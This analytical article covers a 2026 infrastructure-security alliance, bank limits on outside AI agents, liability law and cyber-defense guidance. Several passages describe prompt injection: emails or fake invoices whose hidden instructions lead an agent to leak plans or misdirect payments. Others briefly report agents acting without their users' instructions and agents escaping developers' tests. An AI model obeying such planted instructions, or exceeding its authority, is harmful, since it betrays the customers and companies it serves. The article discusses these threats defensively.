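The alliance's other aim for AI is to promote the secure adoption of language models "by organizations with appropriate security and risk-management safeguards in place." This could mean that companies should add safeguards when they adopt a model, or that only companies that already have safeguards should adopt one. A small utility with no security staff could start adopting a model under the first reading, but should wait under the second.

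A practical version would start by limiting what a model can access. Suppose a power company uses an AI agent to read emails from suppliers and update its repair schedule. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions for the agent to forward the company's network plans. Staff can try to train or filter this behavior out, but denying the agent access to the plans and the ability to send files outside the company is safer. The company would also need the same kind of logs and human approvals as a bank.

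ACI could turn such precautions into a checklist and ask members to report how many of their agents meet it. It did not require this in September. It also didn't promise that members would tell each other when a model misbehaved, although Reuters' sources had expected roughly that kind of sharing.

"Promoting" adoption also suits some members better than others. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell access to models and NVIDIA sells the chips, so they gain when more companies adopt AI. ACI should consult their engineers, who know a great deal about securing these products. But a checklist will be more credible if the banks, airlines and utilities that buy the products have the final word, particularly on when not to use a product.

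### The other four aims

Two of the remaining aims continue ACI's earlier work. One is to create strategies against physical and cyber attacks. For a power company, that might mean guarding substations, storing spare transformers and agreeing with competitors on how to lend them. The other is to build response systems that speed up recovery. Members would need clean backups, ways to reach each other when phones fail, and an agreed order for restoring services. They could measure recovery speed by timing practice recoveries.

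ACI's last two aims are to maintain "strong connectivity" with the administration and Congress, and to advance policy that makes infrastructure more secure. One obvious policy to pursue is renewing the 2015 law on sharing threat data, as electric utilities and other industries have requested (Geller, 2026, *Electric utilities join industries urging renewal of cybersecurity information-sharing law*). Progress on these aims is hard to measure, because a group can hold many meetings in Washington without changing anything. ACI's members and the public may also have different interests when a security rule would be expensive to follow.

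ACI announced no budget, deadline or measure of success for any of its seven aims, and no duties for members. Earlier statements gave only approximate timelines. In May, its leaders described an 18-month plan, which would run until about November 2027. Reuters' sources expected the enlarged group to be fully working by the end of 2026.

### Did the emphasis change?

| Aim in September | In the February mission? | In the May strategy? |
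|---|---|---|
| Handle cyber risk from language models | No | No |
| Protect against physical and cyber attacks | Yes, in general terms | Yes |
| Make open-source code safer | No | No |
| Promote secure adoption of language models | No | No |
| Keep close ties with the administration and Congress | Partly, for crises | Yes |
| Advance public policy | No | Yes |
| Build response and recovery systems | Yes | Yes |

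The three aims about AI and code were all new. Mapping dependencies between sectors, which came first in the May strategy, is not one of the seven aims, although ACI still mentions it when describing its general focus. Open-source code is arguably another hidden dependency, like the satellites and undersea cables ACI had planned to study.

It is harder to tell whether the emphasis also changed between August and September. August reports, such as InvestmentNews's coverage and 中财网's *摩根大通CEO戴蒙牵头组建AI风险跨行业联盟* (2026), mostly described a group that would help companies manage their own AI.

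In September, by contrast, ACI put cyber risk first, and only one of its seven aims was clearly about companies' own use of AI. In November it called preparing for AI-driven cyber threats "an especially urgent part of this work". ACI seems to have moved from safeguards on companies' own AI toward defense against attackers who use AI.

There probably was such a move, but it was smaller than this comparison suggests. Benzinga reported on August 5 that ACI and Dimon had contacted the companies "to discuss cybersecurity collaboration", so defense was part of the proposal from the beginning. The August descriptions also came mainly from two anonymous people, while the September aims were ACI's official text. Some of the difference may be between what those two people expected and what nearly fifty companies were willing to endorse. The phrase "cyber risk created by LLMs" can also include the risk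 that an attacker will trick a company's own AI agent.

The alliance's September aims seem to put less emphasis on ordinary mistakes than the plans described to Reuters in August. The people who spoke to Reuters would probably have considered a railroad's faulty invoice agent a typical problem for the group. Under the September aims, it fits only into secure adoption, and only if "risk-management safeguards" cover errors as well as attacks.

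Companies have good reasons to prefer discussing attackers rather than faulty models. The 2015 law protects them more clearly when they discuss attackers, and they face the same ones. Discussing faulty models could put the banks and airlines in conflict with the members that sell those models.

### The small utilities and banks outside

In May, ACI's leaders wanted members with the resources to contribute to its projects. There is a reasonable case for choosing large companies, because they can spare engineers and can risk trying a safeguard that may not work. Their work can also protect many other companies. If Amazon, Microsoft or Google fixes a flaw in its cloud service, thousands of small customers are safer, even if they have never heard of ACI.

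Many of the organizations with the weakest defenses are outside the alliance. None of the energy companies on the September list is a city-owned utility or a rural cooperative, although these make up most American electric utilities by number. The financial members include no community bank or credit union. David LaFrance, chief executive of the American Water Works Association, told congressional leaders in August that water utilities were "historically under-resourced compared to other critical infrastructure sectors" (AWWA, 2026). Meanwhile, CISA was rolling back some of its services for infrastructure operators, as Alger reported, and small operators are the least able to replace them.

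ACI's reply has become more generous. In May it offered to consult small utilities and learn from their experience of crises. In September it said its work was meant to benefit non-member operators, and promised to share practical advice with operators "of all sizes". By November it expected to add companies "small and large". It has not said how many small companies it will admit, or whether they will pay less.

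Small members would improve ACI's advice, because a water manager with two technicians would quickly notice if a recommendation required twenty. But ACI can't admit every small operator, and many of them need equipment or staff more than advice. It could reach more of them through their suppliers. Persuading the software suppliers Fiserv and FIS to patch faster, for example, could protect more small banks than admitting a few dozen of those banks. Neither company was on ACI's September list of financial and technology members.

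## October 2026: JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts

On October 13, 2026, two weeks after ACI promised to promote the secure adoption of language models, its chairman, Dimon, described a safeguard that JPMorgan had adopted by itself. Asked by an analyst on the bank's third-quarter earnings call about the disruption that AI agents might cause, Dimon said JPMorgan would not allow "just any outside agent to come in inside the company" because that was too risky for customers and for the bank. In *'You don't want rogue agents'*, Hong (2026) connected the remark with Muse, a personal agent that Meta had launched in September to send emails, book travel and help people with their finances.

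### What JPMorgan blocks and what it allows

A JPMorgan spokesperson told Fortune that the bank stops an outside agent when it detects one "attempting to access accounts by obtaining customers’ banking credentials", meaning usernames and passwords. But the spokesperson said the bank supports data sharing that customers have authorized through open banking providers, companies that pass account information from banks to other apps.

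Muse therefore can't log in to a Chase account with a customer's password and pay a bill. But it gets its financial data through Plaid, an open banking provider, and the spokesperson's statement doesn't rule out that access. Headlines that Dimon had barred Muse from JPMorgan accounts were too broad.

According to 金融界's *摩根大通(JPM.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese account of the call, the bank also blocks screen scraping, in which software logs in as the customer and copies data from the page. InternetUA's *Необхідні обмеження. Банки США блокують ШІ-агентам доступ до фінансових рахунків клієнтів* (2026) reported that the limits currently apply to agents that retail customers use. They don't affect the bank's own agents, which Dimon said it would keep using, including to serve customers. His phrase "just any" could still allow outside agents that the bank has checked, though he did not describe how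 an agent might qualify.

Other large banks set similar limits. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reported that four of the biggest American banks turned away agents using a customer's login. Albu's *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (2026) described the policies of two of them.

| Company | What it blocks or limits | What it allows or plans |
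|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Agents that use customers' credentials | Data sharing through open banking providers |
| Citigroup | Agents that log in or make transactions on its digital platforms | Read-only access through certain open banking providers |
| Bank of America | Agents' access to consumer deposits, until it settles who is liable | Wants a person to approve money leaving an account |
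| Morgan Stanley | Outside agents on its platforms | No exception reported |
| Charles Schwab | Muse, when it tries to make financial transactions | Plans read-only access through its own connection |

The German bank Scalable Capital has been more permissive. In August it let customers connect ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to its investment platform and place trades through them, Hong reported. But customers had to approve each trade, and the assistants could not make payments or withdraw money.

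### How an agent makes a payment

Suppose a customer asks her agent to pay a plumber $400 and gives it her username and password. The agent, which runs on its developer's computers, opens the bank's website and types them in. The bank doesn't recognize the computer, so it texts a code to her phone. She passes the code on, or the agent finds it if it has access to her messages. The agent can now do almost anything she could do on the site, including adding new payees and emptying her savings account.

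The bank has received a correct password and a correct code from an unfamiliar computer, just as it would if a thief had tricked the customer into giving them away. It can look for other signs, such as a connection from a data center or a form filled in faster than people type. These suggest that software is at work, but the bank can't tell from them whose software it is or whether she sent it. An agent that runs in the browser on her own laptop leaves even fewer clues.

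Sources told Axios that many banks can't tell whether a customer directed an agent's actions. One bank executive said it was hard even to tell agents apart.

Once inside, the agent opens the plumber's email, copies the payment details, enters the amount and confirms. It may misread the bill and send $4,000. The email may also be a fake, with hidden instructions to pay someone else. The bank's fraud model might catch either payment, but a first payment to a new plumber looks unusual even when it is genuine.

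If the developer stores the password after the payment, a thief who breaks into the developer's systems may get many users' passwords at once. When Amazon blocked Muse from its marketplace in September, it said the agent appeared to capture and store customers' credentials, according to PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* (2026). That same month, a coalition of global banks warned that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security, Revell reported in *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* (2026).

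How often this happens is unclear. Axios reported on October 22 that major banks were finding unauthorized agents inside customer accounts, that some appeared to act independently of their users' instructions, and that some had contacted call centers. But the sources were anonymous, and Reuters could not immediately verify the detections, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Morgan Stanley said it had not observed rogue agents on its platforms. Banks can't see what customers tell their agents, so customers may have requested some of the actions that appeared independent.

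Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said the company was blocking dozens of attempts by AI agents each week, but not yet hundreds, InternetUA reported. That is very few for a broker with tens of millions of accounts, although it excludes any agents that Schwab failed to notice.

Some incidents that people cite in support of the blocks involve a different danger from customers' own assistants. Hong mentions a Cloud Security Alliance note about three open-source agents that allegedly worked together to breach at least 27 organizations and took more than 600,000 card records from two of them. Those agents worked for criminals, so blocking customers' assistants would not make JPMorgan any safer from them, or from the agents that escaped from their developers' tests in the summer.

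### A password compared with a data connection

A data connection lets a customer share her account data without the app seeing her password. She chooses her bank in the app, which sends her to the bank's own website to log in and select the accounts she wants to share. The bank then gives the open banking provider a digital pass that works only for those accounts and only for the purposes she agreed to.

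The bank knows which company is using the pass, so it no longer has to guess from typing speed. If the pass allows only reading, a fake invoice can't make the agent send money through it. The customer can also cancel the pass without affecting anything else. If she has shared her password instead, the agent or anyone who has stolen the password from it can get in until she changes it.

Read-only access still has risks. A thief who sees that a customer pays a certain builder every month can write a convincing false invoice. In the United States, an account number and the bank's routing number can also be enough to set up a debit, so some banks give each app a substitute account number that they can switch off.

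The read-only connection is clearly safer than the password, but it is less useful to a customer who wants a bill paid, because the agent can only remind her to pay it.

### Who loses the money

Dimon told analysts that people who use these agents should understand that liability shifts, 金融界 reported. He was partly right, and the details depend mostly on a law that long predates AI agents.

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, which Regulation E implements, protects consumers against unauthorized electronic transfers. A transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the customer starts it without actual authority and she gets no benefit from it. If she reports a stolen password within two business days of learning it was stolen, she loses at most $50. If she takes longer, the limit rises to $500. If she doesn't report an unauthorized transfer within 60 days after the bank sends the statement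 listing it, the limits may not cover transfers made after those 60 days.

The rule makes an exception when a customer gives someone her card or code. She is then responsible for the transfers that person makes, even those that go beyond what she allowed, until she tells the bank that the permission has ended. The official commentary gives the examples of a family member and a co-worker.

Now suppose $4,000 leaves her account, nobody recovers it, and she reports the loss the next day. The likely results are as follows:

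| How the money was lost | Customer's loss | Bank's loss |
|---|---|---|
| A thief stole her password and used it | Up to $50 | At least $3,950 |
| A thief stole her password from the agent's developer and used it | Up to $50 | At least $3,950 |
| The agent paid the wrong person by mistake | $4,000 | None |
| The agent made a payment after she had told the bank its permission was over | Up to $50 | At least $3,950 |
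| A fake invoice deceived the agent into paying a thief | Unsettled | Unsettled |

The third case isn't completely certain either. The exception refers to a "person", which Regulation E defines as a human being or an organization, and software is neither. A court might attribute the agent's actions to its developer, an organization the customer gave access to her account. Or it might treat the agent as her tool, in which case she made the payment herself. She would probably bear the loss either way.

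The fake invoice is harder to classify. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the rule, said in 2021 guidance that a transfer is unauthorized if a thief tricks a customer into revealing her login details and then uses them. If the thief persuades her to send the money herself, the rule generally does not protect her. A deceived agent fits neither case, because the thief never had her password and she did not decide to pay him.

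She could also try to recover the money from the agent's developer, whose terms of service may limit what it owes her. No federal law fully settles how users, developers and the companies that deploy agents should divide such losses, according to 东方财富网's *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent told a House committee on September 15 that AI labs should not get immunity, and that making developers answer for their products was the best way to ensure safety.

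Banks were rapidly rewriting their terms of service in October, Axios reported. Banks can use new terms to forbid customers from sharing passwords with agents, but they can't make customers pay for an ordinary theft, because the 1978 act does not let customers waive its protections.

The bank has a liability problem even where the law favors it. If a customer disputes a transfer, the bank has to prove that it was authorized. In the third case above, JPMorgan would need to show that the customer's own agent, not a thief, sent the $4,000. It may have no good way to do so if the two look the same in its records, and it could then have to pay for a mistake that the law assigns to the customer. This risk is a better argument for keeping agents away from passwords than the more dramatic stories about rogue agents.

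### The deposits that agents could move

Critics attribute Dimon's warning to the threat that AI bots pose to bank profits, an explanation The Business Index gives in the title of *Jamie Dimon Warns Savers Off the AI Bots That Threaten Bank Profits* (2026). The newsletter cites an estimate by the consulting firm McKinsey that £700 billion could leave low-interest accounts in Britain.

That figure is the money that might move, and the banks' lost profit would be a small fraction of it. It is also weak evidence about JPMorgan's position in the United States. In Britain, JPMorgan's Chase app has competed with the established banks for savings since 2021, so JPMorgan might even gain from some of the movement there.

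AI agents could draw deposits away from a bank by moving customers' money to accounts that pay more. A customer who keeps $20,000 in an account that pays no interest when another bank offers 4 percent gives up $800 a year. Most people don't check rates every week, but an agent could, and it could move her money to the other bank and back again the day before her rent is due.

If agents moved $50 billion of such deposits out of JPMorgan, and the bank had to replace the money at 4 percent, it would pay an extra $2 billion a year. That is about 2 percent of the $107 billion in net interest income that the bank expects in 2027, excluding its markets business, according to 金融界. JPMorgan could easily absorb that cost, but it has a strong reason to avoid it.

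American banks were telling regulators of their concern that agents could move idle deposits into products that pay more, according to Albu. JPMorgan's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, acknowledged on the October call that bank shares had reacted when several personal agents came out. He said the competitive pressure was real but not new, since banks had long faced both customers looking for better rates and technology companies with good apps. He said JPMorgan would rather be a customer's main bank than chase all the money that customers move in search of higher rates. The bank was also running a small pilot of its own product, Smart Cash.

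The public has an interest in slowing some withdrawals. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in one day, and the bank failed. If millions of agents reacted to the same rumor, they could empty a weak bank even faster. That is a reason to limit how fast agents can act together, but it hardly applies to one customer who moves $5,000 to a better savings account.

The security argument and the critics' argument can both be correct. JPMorgan's motives would be easier to judge if it had to respond to a safer kind of agent, one that has no password and can only propose a transfer, which the customer then approves in the Chase app. If the money went to the customer's own account at another bank, most of the security problems would be gone, but JPMorgan would still lose the deposit. The critics would have a much stronger case if JPMorgan refused even this.

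Such an arrangement seems compatible with Bank of America's position that a person should approve money leaving an account. Dimon's remarks don't make clear whether JPMorgan would accept it. For now, an agent with read-only access can tell a customer that she is missing out on $800 a year, but she has to move the money herself, and many people won't get around to it.

### The price of access to data

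JPMorgan's refusal to accept passwords also pushes agents toward a connection that it charges for. In 2025 the bank had a dispute with Plaid over access to customers' data, which ended with Plaid agreeing to pay. JPMorgan had found that only 13 percent of data requests to its systems came from customers making transactions, PYMNTS reported.

The bank can reasonably object to running a busy system for other companies for free. But a request a customer didn't make herself may still help her. A budgeting app that checks her balance overnight can warn her before she overdraws, and a personal agent would have to make many such checks. The two companies did not publish the price, so outsiders can't tell whether it only covers JPMorgan's costs or is high enough to discourage competitors.

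The law on this was unsettled when they made the deal. Section 1033 of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act gives consumers a right to their financial data in electronic form. In October 2024 the CFPB issued a rule that would have required banks to share the data for free with the apps their customers chose. Banks sued. In August 2025 the bureau, by then under the Trump administration, reopened the rule and asked whether banks should be able to charge for the data. That October a federal court in Kentucky barred the bureau from enforcing the rule while it reconsidered, which left banks and data companies to negotiate the price.

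Even the 2024 rule, which covered data, would not have given Muse a right to pay bills. One of the rule's purposes was to move apps away from using customers' passwords, so JPMorgan's refusal to accept shared passwords would have fitted it quite well. The bank's fees would have broken the rule, so critics have a stronger case against the fees than against the block.

### One bank's safeguard and a shared one

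JPMorgan could block agents without anyone's agreement, and other large banks announced similar limits within days. ACI, with nearly fifty members to consult, could hardly have moved so quickly. JPMorgan, Citigroup, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and Amazon were all on its September list, but press accounts of their blocks don't mention the alliance.

When banks act separately, however, an agent that JPMorgan turns away for storing passwords can still log in to the same customer's account at a community bank that cannot detect it. Each bank also has to develop its own way of detecting agents, and developers have to meet different conditions at each one. Schwab, for example, plans to let outside models read balances through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to other services, while Citigroup relies on certain open banking providers.

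A shared way for agents to identify themselves would help with the hardest step in the payment described above. Meta is developing one, called Poppy, with Sierra, which makes customer service AI. According to Hong, it is meant to cover how an agent identifies itself, gets the customer's permission and works with a company. Thieves would not label their software honestly, but if all legitimate agents carried a label, a bank could be much more suspicious of software without one.

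Companies that sell agents are writing this standard, so banks will want a say in it, particularly in how customers withdraw permission. ACI would be a natural place for banks to agree on what they need, although Meta was not on its September list. There is time to do this properly because many customers are still hesitant. Only 35 percent of consumers would let an agent access their saved payment credentials, according to PYMNTS Intelligence.

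If the banks agreed to shut out Muse, Meta could call it a group boycott and point to the deposits they stood to keep by doing so. A technical standard that any agent could meet would be much easier to defend, and it could also give banks the records they need to show who made a payment. But it is up to Congress, the CFPB or the courts, not JPMorgan or ACI, to decide who must bear the $4,000 loss when a fake invoice deceives an agent.

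## November and December 2026: the alliance's guidance and the cost of defense

On November 24, 2026, six weeks after Dimon described JPMorgan's block on outside agents, ACI published *The Warning Before the Wave*, a guide to defending companies against attackers who use AI. The guide is for chief executives and senior cyber and technical officers. ACI announced the six new sectors the same day.

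The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure (ACI) also addressed outages, acknowledging that recent failures "have left people wondering how reliable the systems they depend on really are." It explained that companies were replacing old systems and fixing flaws very quickly, and that a change meant to improve a system can interrupt service. ACI was therefore asking companies to make more repairs while preparing their customers for some of those repairs to cause disruptions. JPMorgan's own consumer business had suffered a major system failure that autumn.

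### Is a wave coming?

The title implies that the worst attacks are still ahead. OpenAI, Anthropic and the other signatories had already warned in their August letter that organizations had only months to prepare (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates said he would be "stunned" if any week in the next several years passed without a significant cyber event in the news (Pringle, *Jamie Dimon says using AI for protection is like ‘buying a fire extinguisher’*, 2026). Serious attacks were already in the news often, so his prediction would be easy to fulfill.

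By mid-November, researchers and software makers had recorded more than 100,000 security vulnerabilities in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck credited AI with most of the increase.

A recorded vulnerability is a flaw that somebody has found, reported and had listed in a public catalog. Many of these flaws had been in the software for years, so the total mostly shows how much harder people were looking, not that software got worse. But each entry makes work for defenders. More than 100,000 entries in about 46 weeks comes to over 300 a day. If 5 percent of them affect products that a particular bank uses, its staff have about 16 new flaws to assess every day.

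Attackers were known to have used only about 1.4 percent of the recorded flaws, a share that had barely changed. That helps a security team that can't fix everything, because nearly all the flaws on its list will never hurt anyone, though it is hard to know which ones will. But the total number of recorded flaws had doubled. At that rate, attackers used more than 1,400 of the flaws recorded in 2026, compared with fewer than 700 of those recorded in 2025.

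The true number is probably higher, since some victims never notice a break-in and attackers had little time to use the flaws recorded in October. But it counts flaws rather than attacks, and a single flaw may be used by one spy or by thousands of extortionists. The figures are evidence that attackers have more flaws to work with, but not, so far, of a sudden surge in successful attacks.

The third count, of repairs, comes from Anthropic's public ledger of the flaws its models have found. VulnCheck reviewed the ledger and counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). About 4 percent of the total were marked as fixed. If maintainers fixed all 217 in the seven months since April, fixing the rest at that pace would take about 13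 years.

That projection is surely too pessimistic. Maintainers may have fixed some flaws without anyone updating the ledger, rejected others as duplicates, or received many of the reports only recently. Still, the ledger should worry a bank more than the 100,000 does. Thousands of these flaws may not have patches yet, so however quickly a bank installs patches, it needs other defenses in the meantime.

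JPMorgan had reached a similar view by November 2. Its technology leaders wrote in *200 days into the frontier* (2026) that finding flaws and automating attacks were "moving at warp speed," but fixing the flaws was not. The OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group for the security of industrial equipment, went further after holding four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. Its *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published on November 17, described AI-enabled threats to such equipment as "no longer hypothetical." Roundtables can collect experiences that catalogs miss, but they can't show how common those experiences are.

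### What companies should do

Geller (2026) reported in *Infrastructure security alliance tells CEOs to prioritize assets, test response and recovery* that ACI told chief executives to prioritize their assets and test how they would respond to and recover from an attack. The guidance's other main subjects are access management, patching, supply chains and penetration testing.

These measures work at different points in an attack. An attacker usually has to find a way in, move from the first machine to more valuable ones, and then do damage, such as stealing data or shutting down a service.

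**Ranking essential assets** helps a company decide where to put its other defenses, but doesn't stop any of these steps by itself. A bank might start with a service, such as approving card payments, and list everything the service needs: servers, databases, a telephone connection, perhaps an old machine that checks software licenses. That machine may matter more than the bank's public website. JPMorgan's technology leaders similarly advised chief executives to act first where exposure and potential impact are greatest.

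The work takes staff time and causes arguments. Department heads don't want to hear that their systems are unimportant, because staff will then get to those systems later, both for repairs and for recovery after a failure. This is one reason to address the guidance to chief executives.

**Controlling access** makes it harder for attackers to get in and to move between systems afterwards. A company gives employees and programs only the permissions they need, and closes accounts when their owners leave. If an attacker steals a marketing employee's password, it shouldn't give them access to the payment system.

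Strong access controls may be the most useful measure against ordinary attackers. Microsoft reports that most intrusions into critical infrastructure begin with preventable exposure rather than advanced exploits. Its examples include contractors' accounts that stay open after their projects end and powerful accounts that nobody uses. It traces 12 percent of intrusions to exposed remote services. Microsoft sells products that manage access, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the British AI Security Institute also recommended strong access controls after testing Mythos. These controls help even against a flaw that has no patch, because an attacker who exploits it reaches fewer systems.

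Tighter access gets in people's way. An engineer called at 3 a.m. to repair a failed server may find that she no longer has permission to log in to it. Companies usually keep a few emergency accounts, which they have to guard and check carefully because an attacker would want them too.

**Patching** closes a hole that attackers could use to get in or to move from one machine to another. It can also cause an outage, a risk discussed in the bank case below.

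**Testing suppliers** deals with attackers who enter through a company's trusted connections. In a penetration test, a company pays specialists to break into its systems and explain how they did it. To test the risk from a supplier, the specialists might start with the access its technicians have and see how far into the company they can get. Itron, which provides technology to water, gas and electric utilities in more than 100 countries, disclosed in 2026 that attackers had reached its internal systems. A utility that buys from such a company would want to know in advance what an intruder in the supplier's systems could do to its pumps.

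A careless test can crash the system it is meant to protect. Suppliers may also refuse to take part, and a small one can't host fifty customers' testers one after another. ACI's members could agree on one good test of a common supplier and share the results. For antitrust reasons, each company would still have to decide on its own whether to keep buying from the supplier.

**Rehearsing recovery** prepares a company for an attack that succeeds. The company restores its systems from backups onto clean machines and times the process. It may have planned for four hours and find that the rehearsal takes two days, because the backup of one database was incomplete or the passwords were stored on the system that had failed. A realistic rehearsal requires taking a service down on purpose, usually at night, with some risk that it won't be back by morning.

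Most companies rehearse for short emergencies. In December 2024, MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government, brought together more than 200 people from 70 organizations to rehearse a cyber conflict. It concluded that operators had to prepare for large-scale conflicts lasting weeks to months (MITRE, 2025). That changes what companies have to practice, because staff can't work through the night for that long.

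### A staged update at a bank

In *Fortifying the enterprise* (2026), JPMorganChase's technology leaders wrote in April that repair cycles often exceed "an organization’s capacity for change." To address this, ACI recommended careful testing and staged rollouts in November. A hypothetical case shows what a bank gains from these practices and when it should hurry.

Suppose a bank runs the login system for its mobile app on 2,000 servers, and the maintainers of a program on all of them release a patch for a serious flaw. The bank's staff first test the patch on a copy of the system that no customers use. They also set the bank's outer defenses to block the kind of request that triggers the flaw, which may hold off attackers for a few days.

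The test goes well, but a copy never behaves quite like the real system. On Tuesday night they update 20 servers, which handle 1 percent of logins, and on Wednesday they compare these servers' error rates with those of the other 1,980. On Wednesday night they raise the number to 200, and on Thursday night they update the rest. If errors rise at any point, they put the old version back. They have to check beforehand that this is possible, because some patches change how a program stores data, and the old version may not be able to read the new records.

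Now suppose there is a 3 percent chance that the patch contains a fault the test missed, and that an outage of all 2,000 servers would cost the bank $20 million. Staff would probably notice most faults early:

| Servers updated when staff notice the fault | Share of faults | Cost of the outage |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | $0.2 million |
| 200 | 15% | $2 million |
| 2,000 | 5% | $20 million |

A fault would then cost $1.46 million on average. The chance of a fault is 3 percent, so the expected cost is about $44,000. If the bank updated every server on Tuesday night, the expected cost would be 3 percent of $20 million, or $600,000. Staging the update lowers the expected cost by about $556,000.

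But staging leaves most of the servers vulnerable for two more days. If a break-in would cost $200 million, staging is worthwhile only if the delay raises the chance of one by less than about 0.28 percentage points.

For most flaws, the added chance is much smaller than that. Attackers use only about 1.4 percent of recorded flaws against anyone, let alone against this bank in these two days. But if they are already using this flaw against other banks' login systems, the chance could be several percent, and the bank should go through the same stages in a few hours instead of two days. It would still catch most crashes, though it might miss a fault that appears only when many customers check their balances on payday.

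The bank's harder problem is the number of patches. If two such patches arrive every day and each takes three nights to install, staff have about six rollouts under way at once. If errors then rise, they may not know which patch to remove. Bundling patches reduces the number of rollouts but makes a faulty patch harder to identify. Replacing old systems would help more in the long run, because a bank with fewer kinds of software has fewer patches to install. In November, JPMorgan's technology leaders told companies to stop assuming that stable technology is safe.

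### How the guidance compares with CI Fortify

On May 5, 2026, CISA had launched CI Fortify, an initiative that asked infrastructure operators to prepare for a worse scenario. It concerns operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *CISA’s “CI Fortify” Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026), operators should assume that a geopolitical conflict has made telephone lines, internet connections and suppliers unreliable, and that attackers already have some access to their control systems.

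CISA had recent evidence for the second assumption. On April 7, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, six federal agencies confirmed that Iranian attackers were exploiting internet-connected control devices in the water and energy sectors and in government facilities. Some operators had suffered disruptions and financial losses.

CISA asks operators to develop two abilities, isolation and recovery. To isolate itself, a water utility would disconnect its pumps and treatment equipment from its office network and from outside companies, and keep the water running. Well in advance, it has to decide which customers must have water, such as hospitals and military bases, and how much they need. It also has to work out which equipment can provide that much and what that equipment depends on. Then it plans to run safely for weeks to months without its suppliers' remote support or cloud software.

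For recovery, CISA wants operators to document their systems, back up important files, and practice replacing damaged equipment and running things by hand. It also warns that a recovery procedure may depend on a licensing server that the operator can no longer reach.

The American Hospital Association (2026) praised the guidance as timely and pointed out that isolation could let essential services continue during an emergency without a complete shutdown. Isolation works better for a water plant than for a bank. The plant can pump water without the internet, though it may stop sending bills. A bank that cuts itself off from other banks and card networks can't settle payments, which is its main service, so banks have to rely more on keeping attackers out and recovering quickly.

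That may explain why ACI's guidance had a different emphasis from CISA's, since about a third of ACI's members in September were financial companies. ACI put more weight on the risks of constantly repairing software, a daily problem for companies that have a lot of it. It also gave AI as the reason for urgency, while CISA's advice applies whether an attacker uses Mythos, a stolen password or a disgruntled employee.

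Few of the measures in ACI's guidance are new. Ranking assets and rehearsing recovery are both in CI Fortify. CISA urged chief executives to include their security chiefs in decisions about risk and to treat security spending as a top priority in *Shields Up*, its guidance from around the time of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. But the advice now comes from the heads of fifty large companies, some of whom are customers, and a chief executive who ignored a federal agency may listen to them.

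Both sets of guidance are voluntary, but Crowell & Moring warns that operators will find CISA's baseline hard to ignore after an incident, when insurers, regulators and courts ask how they had prepared. ACI's members could face the same questions about their own guidance, and would find it awkward to argue that the advice was unreasonable.

### The AI that companies run themselves

When ACI presented the guidance, it said AI gives both attackers and defenders new capabilities. It did not discuss what happens when a company's own AI system fails or an attacker takes control of it, although the secure adoption of language models had been one of ACI's seven aims in September.

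Nine days later, three scholars at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington, published a paper on this subject. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) argues that operators are adopting AI faster than they are learning to safeguard it. Bob Kolasky knows ACI's history well because he used to run the CISA center whose first project was the Tri-Sector group.

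The scholars compare the situation with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities gained a lot from this but have struggled with cyber threats ever since. The scholars think the stakes are higher with AI. A model failure at a bank may give a customer an unnecessary fraud alert, they write, while the failure of an AI control system at a utility may leave customers without power or water.

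The comparison slightly understates the harm banks can cause. A fraud model that went wrong after an update could decline millions of genuine card payments on a Saturday afternoon, leaving people unable to buy food or fuel. But the general point is sound, because a utility can't undo a night without heat the way a bank can usually refund a mistaken charge.

ACI's guidance covers some of the problem the paper describes. The scholars worry that AI will gradually replace workers and leave fewer chances for a person to step in. A recovery rehearsal could reveal this if the company switches off its AI tools during the exercise. For example, an electric utility might use AI to balance its network and have cut its control room staff from twelve people to five. In principle it can still run the network by hand, as CISA recommends, but a rehearsal might show that none of the five has ever done it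 and that the people who had are retired.

Testing suppliers could also help with the scholars' concern that AI depends on the infrastructure it helps to run. A data center needs power and water, and the utility may need a model running in that data center to restore the center's power. A supplier test that looks only for ways to break in would miss this circular dependence.

Ordinary security measures help much less when an AI agent makes a bad decision while working as designed. Ranking assets doesn't determine which decisions an agent may make, and patching doesn't correct its judgment. To guard against bad decisions, a company needs limits on the agent itself, along with logs and human approvals.

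Technology leaders at JPMorgan, an ACI member, wrote on November 2 that security has to advance as companies race to deploy AI agents. The bank's chief information officer, Lori Beer, stressed the need to balance risk and innovation (Holland, 2026, *JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs underscore security in AI plans*). Outside ACI, Larry Clinton, the president of the Internet Security Alliance, described a project in which security chiefs from defense, finance, healthcare, energy and IT assessed the gaps that adopting AI was creating in their sectors.

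ACI may well publish separate advice on this. The Carnegie scholars would want it soon, since they argue that companies should build in safeguards now because changing course may be too difficult and expensive once AI is deeply embedded in critical systems.

### "Buying a fire extinguisher from the arsonists"

At a November event a few days after JPMorgan's outage, Dimon compared using frontier models for cyber defense to "buying a fire extinguisher from the arsonists." The Financial Times first reported the remark on December 6, citing people familiar with it, and 中财网 published a detailed retelling in Chinese. The heads of two other large banks told the newspaper, on condition of anonymity, that they too resented paying AI developers to help fix weaknesses that the developers' technology had exposed. An adviser to large American banks said "annoyed" would be a mild word for how bank executives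 felt.

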